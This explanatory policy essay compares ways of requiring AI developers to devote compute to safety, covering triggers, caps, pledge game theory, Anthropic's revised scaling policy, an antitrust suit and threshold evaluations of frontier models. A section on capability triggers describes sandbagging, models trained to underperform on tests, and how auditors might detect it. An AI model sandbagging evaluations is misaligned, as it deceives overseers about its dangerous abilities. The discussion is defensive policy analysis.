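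The worked example is slightly looser than the cap. Compute for capabilities falls from 66 percent of the total to 20 percent. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to research with little effect on capabilities. That research grows from 4 percent of the total to 11 percent, but the cap doesn't require this. A company could give all the freed compute to customers and do no extra safety research.

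Compute growth helps to explain why such a severe cut might cause only a year's delay. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, 15 percent of its compute will equal 66 percent of its current compute in about 13 months. At any date, the capped company would have about as much compute for capabilities research as it would otherwise have had 13 months earlier.

Its models need not be 13 months behind, because research speed doesn't rise in proportion to compute. Gan assumes that halving the compute for capabilities research slows progress by only about 30 percent. Under Gan's equations, a developer that would otherwise take 18 months to get from fully automated coding to AI better than top experts would take about 27 months if it cut capabilities research from 66 percent of its compute to 15 percent. That nine-month delay is close enough to Dean and Larsen's estimate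 to make theirs plausible, especially since their cap might take effect before AI has fully automated coding. But the agreement is weak evidence, because Gan took the 18-month figure from a worked example by the same research group.

The AI Futures Project's August plan used minimum shares to similar effect. The minimum for safety would start low, at perhaps 5 percent of compute. Companies would eventually have to give at least 70 percent of their compute to customers and at least 25 percent to safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Unlike the 15 percent cap, this rule would ensure that safety research grew.

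The group also identified a weakness in any constant percentage. It gains time mostly while models are still relatively weak, but time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with the safety work. A capability trigger is better in this respect. But a cap applies to everyone from the start, while conditional rules, as Lifland points out, can bind one company and not another, or bind a company one week and not the next.

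### Shares that rise with size or lead

The share could also rise in bands, like income tax. Suppose a company owes 5 percent of its first 10 units of compute, 15 percent of the next 30 and 30 percent of everything above 40. Sorrel would owe half a unit, which it already spends. Juniper would owe 5 units, or 12.5 percent of its compute, and Tamarind 23 units, or 23 percent. Because each higher rate applies only to the compute in its band, growing past a boundary never causes a sudden jump in what a company owes.

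These rates would run against the companies' own incentives. In Tsoy's model, a larger business buys more safety training in total but less in proportion to its size, so the biggest company would need the largest proportional increase. It can probably afford this, and its models are more likely to be at the frontier. A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, uses size in a related way, since its full licensing scheme would apply only above very large thresholds for revenue and AI spending, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*.

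However, a company's size is only a rough guide to danger. A small company could train an unusually capable model, and a huge one might use most of its chips to serve old models. Bands also give a company a reason to split up or to leave some of its compute with a partner.

Basing part of the pledge on a company's lead would follow Fudenberg and Koh's result that restraint matters most from the company in front. Tamarind might owe one extra percentage point for every ECI point by which it leads its nearest rival. With a four-point lead, it would owe 9 percent. But leads are often small and depend on the measure. In November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but was three points behind on a rival index from Artificial Analysis. Under the ECI, neither company would owe anything extra. The extra charge would therefore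 disappear when the race was closest and companies were under the most pressure to cut corners.

### What the three companies would owe

The table assumes that any extra safety compute comes from capabilities research. In each cell, the first number is safety compute and the second is what remains for capabilities research.

| Formula | Tamarind (100 units) | Juniper (40 units) | Sorrel (10 units) |
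|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 / 50 | 2 / 20 | 0.5 / 5 |
| A third of research compute | 18.3 / 36.7 | 7.3 / 14.7 | 1.8 / 3.7 |
| 25 percent of compute at 205 points | 25 / 30 | 2 / 20 | 0.5 / 5 |
| Capabilities research capped at 15 percent | at least 5 / 15 | at least 2 / 6 | at least 0.5 / 1.5 |
| Share rising in bands | 23 / 32 | 5 / 17 | 0.5 / 5 |

The flat third and the 205-point trigger both produce a total of 27.5 units of safety compute here, but Tamarind provides two-thirds of it under the flat third and over nine-tenths under the trigger.

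Tamarind now has 2.5 times as much compute for capabilities research as Juniper. The flat third and the cap preserve that ratio, but the bands reduce it to 1.9 and the trigger to 1.5. Tamarind would have good reason to resist the trigger, though the imbalance might not last. If every company's score rose by 15 points a year, Juniper would reach 205 about seven weeks after the test and Sorrel after a year.

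The cap reduces capabilities research far more than the other formulas do. It frees 52.5 units across the three companies but doesn't guarantee that any of them go to safety research. It may also be hardest on Sorrel, the smallest company, which might not be able to train a competitive model with 1.5 units, while Tamarind's 15 units would still exceed Sorrel's entire supply.

### Taking the compute from customers or from research

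The table would look different if the extra safety compute came from customers. Gan's model compares the two sources. In it, a regulator divides a single developer's compute to minimise the chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI. The regulator can cut customers' service only by a limited amount and can't delay any capability by more than 12 months.

At any moment, the danger in the model is

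(h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S).

Here h is the danger per month of having a model at the current level of ability, k is the danger of each further step up, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A developer that slows down spends more months exposed to h at each level, but it also reaches each level with more safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of danger.

Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that when safety gets 5 percent of compute, half of the safety learning would have happened with no dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Raising that share fivefold, to 25 percent, therefore makes learning only 62 percent faster.

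Gan sets the limit on lost service at 11.5 percent of what customers would receive during the 18-month period, or about two months' worth. If the added safety compute comes only from customers, at a constant rate, safety's share can rise from 5 percent to 14.8 percent, and the customers' share falls from 45 percent to 35.2 percent. Gan finds that taking the next bit of safety compute from capabilities research reduces the danger by 25 percent more than taking it from customers, because it also slows the developer down. But the delay also harms customers, especially if they could use the chips freed when the research ends.

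If customers could use all of those chips, taking compute from customers removes 0.084 units of danger per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking it from research. If customers could use none of the chips, taking compute from research is better, removing 0.111 units of danger per unit of lost service. Gan's threshold, where customers get 63.5 percent of compute after research ends, lies between these two cases.

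That threshold rises as the regulator asks for more, because each further cut hurts customers more than the last. If customers alone paid for a 25 percent safety share, they would lose about a quarter of their service during the period, more than twice Gan's baseline limit. Once the limit reaches 34.5 percent, taking chips from capabilities research does less harm than taking them from customers, whatever happens to the research chips afterwards. It is therefore reasonable to meet a modest pledge by cutting customer service, but a very large one should come at least partly from research.

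The answer also depends on the share of compute that research takes to begin with, and it flips towards capabilities research once that share exceeds about 64 percent. Anthropic could be on either side of that threshold. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes on something other than paying customers, which would put the company above the threshold. But Gan also gives 27 to 38 percent as the most that paying customers could account for, and the upper figure leaves only 62 percent. Some of the remainder must also be safety work or free use.

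### From 75 percent to 51

In Gan's calibration, safety work paid for by customers, with more of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent. These results depend on assumed numbers, and Gan says they are not estimates of the real probability.

The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. Gan's assumption about how well safety research works comes from the same example. The group supposed that careful regulation could reduce the 75 percent to about 40, and Gan treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing. This implies that each month of safety research at the original 5 percent share lowers all later danger by about 8 percent, but nobody has measured such a rate.

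Both results reflect the same finding, that the policy removes about half of the danger. The model adds up danger over time into a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When the policy lowers the probability from 75 to 51 percent, H falls from 1.39 to 0.71. When it lowers the probability from 25 to 14 percent, H falls from 0.29 to 0.15. The reader has to supply the starting probability.

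The benefit of slowing down shrinks if safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes. Below about 16 percent of the assumed productivity, taking compute from capabilities research reduces the danger less than taking it from customers, because the extra months of exposure outweigh what the developer learns during them.

Gan's result that safety compute should come early relative to what customers get is more useful for choosing a formula, and it counts against a late trigger. If customers paid to raise the safety share from 5 to 25 percent for the whole 18 months, the danger at the end would be 62 percent lower than without the increase. If the increase came only in the last four months, about the time models now take to gain five ECI points, the danger would be 19 percent lower.

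### The reward for a low score

A capability trigger also gives developers a reason to want a low test score. If Tamarind reported 203 instead of 207, it would have to devote 5 units of compute a month to safety instead of 25. Its models would take about three months to gain four points, and by then Tamarind would have saved 64 million chip-hours, worth $160 million at $2.50 an hour.

Replacing the sudden jump with a gradual rise doesn't reduce the total Tamarind can save by underreporting. Suppose the safety share rises by half a percentage point for every ECI point, from 5 percent at 165 to 25 percent at 205. Underreporting by four points now saves Tamarind only 2 million chip-hours a month, but over the 32 months of the climb the total is again 64 million. The main advantage of the gradual rise is that Tamarind would have to keep its scores low for years instead of months, which gives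 auditors and unhappy employees many more chances to expose it.

Besides testing half-heartedly, Tamarind could train its model to do badly on tests, which is known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could give the model extra training on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and use AI to search the company's research for signs of sandbagging. The group would also include private benchmarks, which are harder to game because the company can't see the questions in advance.

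Even an honestly reported score can understate how dangerous a company's models are. If the trigger covers only public models, Tamarind can keep its 207-point model internal and use it to build the next one. The group therefore wants auditors to see test results for internal models too. Tamarind could also train a specialist model that is excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else. An index that averages many abilities would underrate that model, so the group suggests focusing the measure on risky abilities such as automating AI research.

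Other triggers don't depend on test scores. A calendar date, such as the January 2027 start of Dean and Larsen's cap, is the hardest to misstate because no company can underreport it, but it may start the duty too early or too late. A model's age is almost as hard to misstate if an auditor can see the training logs. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This delay holds a company back further when models are improving quickly.

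A trigger could instead depend on the compute used to train a model. This compute leaves records, but companies could still manipulate how they count it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes seven principles to reduce such gaming without discouraging companies from managing risks. If the total included compute used for safety tests, for example, Tamarind could stay below the limit by testing less. A compute limit also goes out of date as developers learn to train better models with the same number of chips.

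Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested another measure for pacing, the perplexity of its base models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that has been through only pretraining. A company could not change this number by teaching its finished model to fail tests. But the number would not reflect any ability the model gained in later training, and the company could still influence the result by choosing the text.

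Companies could guard a score-based trigger against underreporting by adding a date. Tamarind might pledge 25 percent of its compute when its models reach 205 points or on 1 July 2028, whichever comes first. If progress speeds up, a thorough test could trigger the pledge before that date. If Tamarind underreports its scores, it can delay the pledge only until July 2028, about nine months before models would reach 205 points at the current rate.

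## Whether rival companies keep safety pledges

All of these formulas assume that a company will keep its pledge when a rival pulls ahead. Anthropic's record gives some reason to doubt that. From 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its capability thresholds and safeguards, committed the company to pause if it couldn't make a model acceptably safe. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of the policy without that promise.

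### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic described its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own commitments are fairly modest. For example, it will keep its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation.

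Anthropic's earlier promise to pause was weaker than it sounded. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote to the policy. In the first version, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent protection had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds. Every commitment was therefore conditional in principle, but many people thought the pause was binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

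OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it has promised to announce any such change. Outsiders can see a rival's release, but OpenAI would presumably judge for itself whether the safeguards were comparable.

Under Anthropic's new policy, Williams and Freund explain, the company also begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Previously it began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had none. If every developer had followed the old rule, all would have started with strong safeguards and had no reason to weaken them, but if every developer follows the new one, each may wait for the others to strengthen theirs first.

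Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It concedes that this hasn't happened yet. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Shakeel Hashim for Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its promises would lead to legislation or a treaty, but that they hadn't.

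Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's commitments, said the old ones created pressure to understate models' abilities in internal risk assessments, because a high rating could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Tamarind would have the same incentive under a 205-point trigger, and Karnofsky's account comes from inside a leading developer.

Hashim accepted the logic but thought "cannot" should be "will not". Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also pointed out that a company that paused would alarm governments far more than one that published a report admitting to unacceptable risk and released the model anyway. Anthropic could have replaced the pause with promises it could keep alone, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Still, they ended up more favourable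 than they began, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept.

Part of Anthropic's argument fits Fudenberg and Koh's result that only the leader's restraint makes anyone safer. Anthropic told Transformer that it would keep its original commitments if it had a substantial lead, but the leading developers are so close together that this condition may rarely be met. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November also showed that a company can slow down, at least briefly, without having promised to.

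### What it takes to hold two rivals to a pledge

Suppose two rival companies, Tamarind and Juniper, both pledge to be careful. If both keep their word, each earns 6. If both are careless, accidents and rushed products leave each with 3. If only one is careless, it wins customers from its rival and earns 8, while the rival earns 1. The table lists Tamarind's earnings first.

| | Juniper is careful | Juniper is careless |
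|---|---|---|
| Tamarind is careful | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Tamarind is careless | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Tamarind gains 2 by being careless whatever Juniper does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if Juniper is careful, and 3 instead of 1 if Juniper isn't. Juniper faces the same choice, so without enforcement both are careless and earn 3 each, when they could have earned 6 each by being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

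A penalty can change the outcome. If the chance of detection is q and a company that is caught loses F, a company that breaks the pledge loses q × F on average. The pledge holds only if q × F is greater than 2. The penalty must therefore exceed 4 if the chance of detection is 50 percent, and 20 if it is 10 percent. At 26 percent, the imperfect auditor's chance in one of the earlier sampling examples, the penalty must exceed 7.7, which is almost everything a company would earn by cheating successfully.

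A company with more to gain from breaking its pledge needs a larger penalty to deter it. Suppose Tamarind is close to a breakthrough and would earn 12 by being careless alone. Its gain from breaking the pledge is then 6, so with a 50% chance of detection the penalty must exceed 12. A penalty of 5 would deter Juniper but not Tamarind. Juniper would then keep its pledge and earn 1, and it would be better off if it could withdraw from the pledge.

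Companies can also withdraw from a pledge openly. Anthropic announced the change in its policy, so nobody had to detect it, and the penalty was a loss of trust among people who had believed the promise. A penalty for secret cheating doesn't address open withdrawal. One remedy would be a long notice period, so that a company couldn't withdraw just as the pledge became burdensome.

Rivals can also punish a breach themselves. If Tamarind breaches its pledge and Juniper responds by being careless for the next period, Tamarind earns 3 instead of 6 in that period. A loss of 3 is enough to deter Tamarind if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. But a company that expects to win the race with a single breach has little reason to care about the next period.

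The table shows why a company might want to abandon a pledge, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic is right that a company pausing alone could make the world less safe. The two companies' payoffs leave out the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

### Letting companies choose whether to commit

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which companies can choose whether to make a binding pledge. Companies compete in pairs for a large prize over many rounds. Safe work costs extra and proceeds at a speed of 1. Unsafe work avoids this cost and proceeds at a higher speed, s, which is 1.5 in the main examples. If an unsafe company wins, a disaster may wipe out all its gains.

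Without pledges, when the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the companies do better if both are safe whenever the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent when s is 1.5. But if only one company is unsafe, it takes the whole prize, so safe behaviour spreads by itself only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, companies that copy their more successful rivals usually end up unsafe, although all of them would prefer that everyone were safe.

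Han and colleagues then let the two companies commit to safety before they start. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and it lowers each company's payoff in every round because the company has given up its other options. This creates five strategies.

| Strategy | Commits? | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the other company commits, otherwise unsafe; punishes a partner that cheats |
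| Quiet partner | Yes | The same, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Independent | No | Always safe |

An enforcer punishes a cheat by slowing it down, which also slows the enforcer. In the main examples, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of an honest company. The enforcer's own speed falls from 1 to 0.7 in some of these examples and to zero in others.

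Commitments help most when the risk is in the lower part of the range between 33 and 78 percent, where enforcers become the most common type. An enforcer acts safely only with companies that have committed, so open risk-takers can't profit from its caution. When punishment is expensive, adding commitments still reduces unsafe behaviour compared with punishment alone, but some cheats survive. At higher risks independents take over, presumably because they act just as safely without the cost of committing. At low risks open risk-takers dominate. Han and colleagues count this as a success, because punishing every unsafe company would have suppressed risk-taking that benefited the group.

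An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results. The punishment helps less if it only slows a cheating company to a speed of 1, the same as an honest company's.

The model probably makes voluntary pledges look more effective than they would be. In the model, a company always finds out when its partner has been unsafe, whereas real companies would have to rely on auditors. Unsafe development is also better for the group in the model whenever the risk of disaster is below a third, because a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's winnings and harms nobody else. If a disaster could kill people outside the industry, a risk far below a third would be unacceptable. The enforcer's threat to be unsafe with companies that don't commit would then endanger the public too.

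### Rules that bind only one party

Regulators can impose a standard on companies that won't commit, but a weak standard can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supplier that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Both can make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

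To illustrate the effect with their equations, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally, and a company that adds x units pays x². With no rule, each company adds one unit, so the product's safety is 2 and each makes a profit of 3.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8, which the product already exceeds. The supplier now knows that the specialist will have to reach 1.8 even if it starts from nothing, so the supplier stops investing. Safety falls to 1.8. The supplier earns 3.6, while the specialist does all the work and earns 0.36.

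| Rule | Safety of the product | Supplier earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| At least 1.8 from the specialist | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| At least 2 from the supplier and 4 in the finished product | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last row shows how a binding rule can serve as a joint commitment. Each company gets only half the revenue from the safety it adds, so without a rule each adds too little. When the rule requires both to do more, each pays for its own extra work but also gains from the other's, and both earn more than they would without the rule. Promises that the companies were free to break would not have achieved this.

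This result depends on the details of the model. Tsoy used a different cost formula and several competing specialists, and found no such backfire. In that model, a minimum standard for either party raised investment in safety, although a strict one could reduce the supplier's profits enough to drive it out of the market. Neither model includes rival frontier developers, so they don't show what would happen if a rule bound Anthropic and not OpenAI. The idea of a joint commitment does apply to Tamarind and Juniper, because a law that penalised carelessness by both could raise their earnings from 3 to 6. That gives even selfish companies a reason to ask for such a law. Anthropic likewise says in its policy that third-party oversight of all the relevant frontier developers is probably the best way to apply its industry recommendations.

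### Agreements between competitors

Tamarind and Juniper could also try to reach the same result by contract. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, a pacing agreement whose only purpose is to limit output is illegal "per se", meaning that the court doesn't weigh its effects, and even a compelling safety reason probably wouldn't make it legal. If the limit is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court instead applies the "rule of reason" and compares the agreement's benefits to competition with its harms.

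The antitrust risk therefore depends on the form of the pledge. The law firm distinguishes companies that agree to slow down together from companies that fund safety research together but each set their own timetable. By that reasoning, a shared cap on capabilities research would be riskier than a shared minimum for safety research, even though the minimum might also take chips from capabilities research. An existing law on joint research gives partial protection. The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, had not replaced them by July 2026.

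On 18 September, six days after Amodei's call to slow down, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They asked to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow progress and that this makes the subscriptions worth less. Most of their evidence is public. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

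The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own and, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They argue in their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They have a precedent from 1978, when the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work.

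The companies could reply that publicly agreeing with an essay isn't the same as making an agreement. Altman's most concrete promise that day was to give independent evaluators employee-like access, which OpenAI can do without coordinating with anyone. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work.

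The case was still at an early stage in the autumn. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November, a judge refused to separate it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). No court seems to have ruled on whether the four companies made an illegal agreement.

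Whatever the outcome, the suit shows why companies might prefer vague pledges. To trust each other, Tamarind and Juniper would want exact limits, an auditor, a penalty for cheating, and a clause releasing each company if the other broke its pledge. A contract with all four would be strong evidence of an agreement to restrict output. General statements of support are much safer in court, but an auditor can't check them.

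### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the large developers a cartel the day after Amodei's essay. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies writing them and deciding how fast the technology advances. He compared their plans with the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the SEC gave official status to three rating firms without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and the companies whose bonds they rated paid them. The firms later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

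OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's proposal for an industry body to test the most powerful systems before release, according to the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt. The body would be modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and most of its money would probably come from the industry. If the largest companies pay for the tests and help to design them, they could favour standards that they already meet and that smaller rivals can't afford. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar objection, that government rules would burden new companies more than established ones.

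But Gomez's charge combines two concerns that affect Cohere differently. Costly entry requirements would hurt the company, while a slowdown limited to the most advanced models would probably help it by giving it more time to catch up. Anthropic has also said that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A cartel normally restricts output to raise prices, whereas Amodei wants outside evaluators and government involvement. His motives can't settle the legal question, though, because an agreement can restrict competition even if everyone who signs it is sincere.

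Two days later, Gomez told an investment conference that Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules should raise red flags, and that solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He is closer to Amodei on this point than the word "cartel" implies, since both want a government role, and even the plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for one. In September, the obstacle was the government itself. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*), although he signed the voluntary White House Accord with six technology companies later that month.

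## How developers decide that a model is below a danger threshold

A pledge such as ptd's 25 percent at 205 points takes effect at a certain level of danger, so someone must decide when a model has reached that level. Developers decide this themselves for the thresholds in their own safety policies, usually shortly before they release the model. In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had crossed its top threshold for cybersecurity but not its top threshold for biology. That same month, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had crossed the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the second. Anthropic also found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own research.

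### Astra and cybersecurity

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

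OpenAI published that post on 7 August. The night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it had concluded that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It had not yet shown that Astra could do these things, but it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and the company began releasing the model two days later, a decision that critics disputed.

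Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because Astra could have seen these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and got in through a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

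The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts, who gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and the core of an operating system and told it to break in. They watched for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

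Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The makers of the browser and the operating system received reports of the flaws, so they could confirm them. The public can't confirm them because OpenAI withheld the products' names to protect people who hadn't yet updated their software.

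OpenAI cautiously classified Astra as Critical, but a strict reading of its wording would have allowed it to decide otherwise. One browser and one operating system are arguably not "many" systems, and Irregular's results also weigh against a Critical rating.

### Astra and biology

OpenAI rates a model High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI uses four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and compares Astra's scores with thresholds based on human experts' performance. It trains its models to refuse some of these questions, so it also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success.

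| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as successes | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Correcting published lab procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished lab procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

The result of the third test depends on how refusals are counted. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, or 63 percent. The 90 percent figure also counts as correct the 16 questions it refused or avoided. To reach the bar of 48, it would have needed to know the answers to 10 of those 16. It got 38 of the other 44 right, so it probably did, unless the questions it refused were much harder.

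OpenAI treated Astra as High, as a precaution, because three of the four scores were above the bar. It added that studies of novices working in real laboratories might change this conclusion.

The Critical threshold covers models that could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or complete the whole engineering process without people. To test for this, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of laboratory experiments, such as how changes to a protein would affect its function. Astra scored below the bar on all four tests, including 0.40 on the protein test against a bar of 0.60. These tests are indirect, because predicting how a harmless protein behaves is only one sign of the ability to design a pathogen. The bars are also uncertain. OpenAI says three were difficult to set, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

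SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested versions of Astra before release, including one that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on virology troubleshooting but did no better than Sol on two other knowledge tests. The system card includes these scores but no verdict from SecureBio on whether Astra was Critical. Britain's AI Security Institute also had early access, but its results in the card cover how Astra behaves and how easily people can monitor it.

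OpenAI also found that Astra was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on tests it ran itself, including one in which Astra had to fix 41 real bugs from the company's experiments. Astra fixed 78 percent of them, which OpenAI says is below the threshold.

### Opus 5.5 and the models before it

Anthropic's first chemical and biological threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use known weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapon and depends mainly on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. Anthropic has treated its leading models as past CB-1 for some time, and it treats even Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, the same way (Anthropic, 2026). The harder question for Opus 5.5 was whether it had reached CB-2.

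That question had become difficult well before September. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, then its most powerful model, was below CB-2, but said the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion in July about Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards.

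*Parv Mahajan's Shortform* agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5 but called the reasoning "deeply flawed". Opus 5 had matched or beaten Mythos 5 on almost every automated biology test, and Anthropic had skipped studies with human participants because it didn't have time. Anthropic relied instead on Opus 5 being weaker in general and on an early version having done worse at one long biological task.

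Comparing a model with its predecessor is an easy way to rule out a danger, and it works if the new model is weaker at the dangerous task. There was some reason to think Claude Opus 5 met this condition. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the model was weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats partly because Anthropic had avoided the relevant training. But comparing general ability is a poor substitute for testing dangerous abilities directly, and any mistake about Mythos 5 carries over to every model that Anthropic clears by comparison with it. The method also fails whenever the new model is the strongest so far.

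### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

Anthropic's finding on research pace combines judgements about how fast its research is going, how much of the change is due to AI, and whether the change will last. The company used to rely on tests of what a model could do alone. By November 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, its models did so well on most of these tests that the decision depended largely on a survey of its staff.

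Anthropic's reasoning about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much room developers have for judgement. *Section 2*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that AI had made staff about four times as productive, but that Anthropic did not think this had sped up progress to the same degree. Anthropic could trace the recent gains to advances by human researchers, and it investigated early claims of big contributions from AI and found that they did not hold up.

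Making staff faster doesn't shorten the time they spend waiting for chips. If AI makes half of the work in a project four times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 62.5 percent of the original time, which makes research 1.6 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to speed up two-thirds of the work. The same fourfold gain could therefore put Anthropic above or below its threshold, depending on an estimate of how its researchers divide their time.

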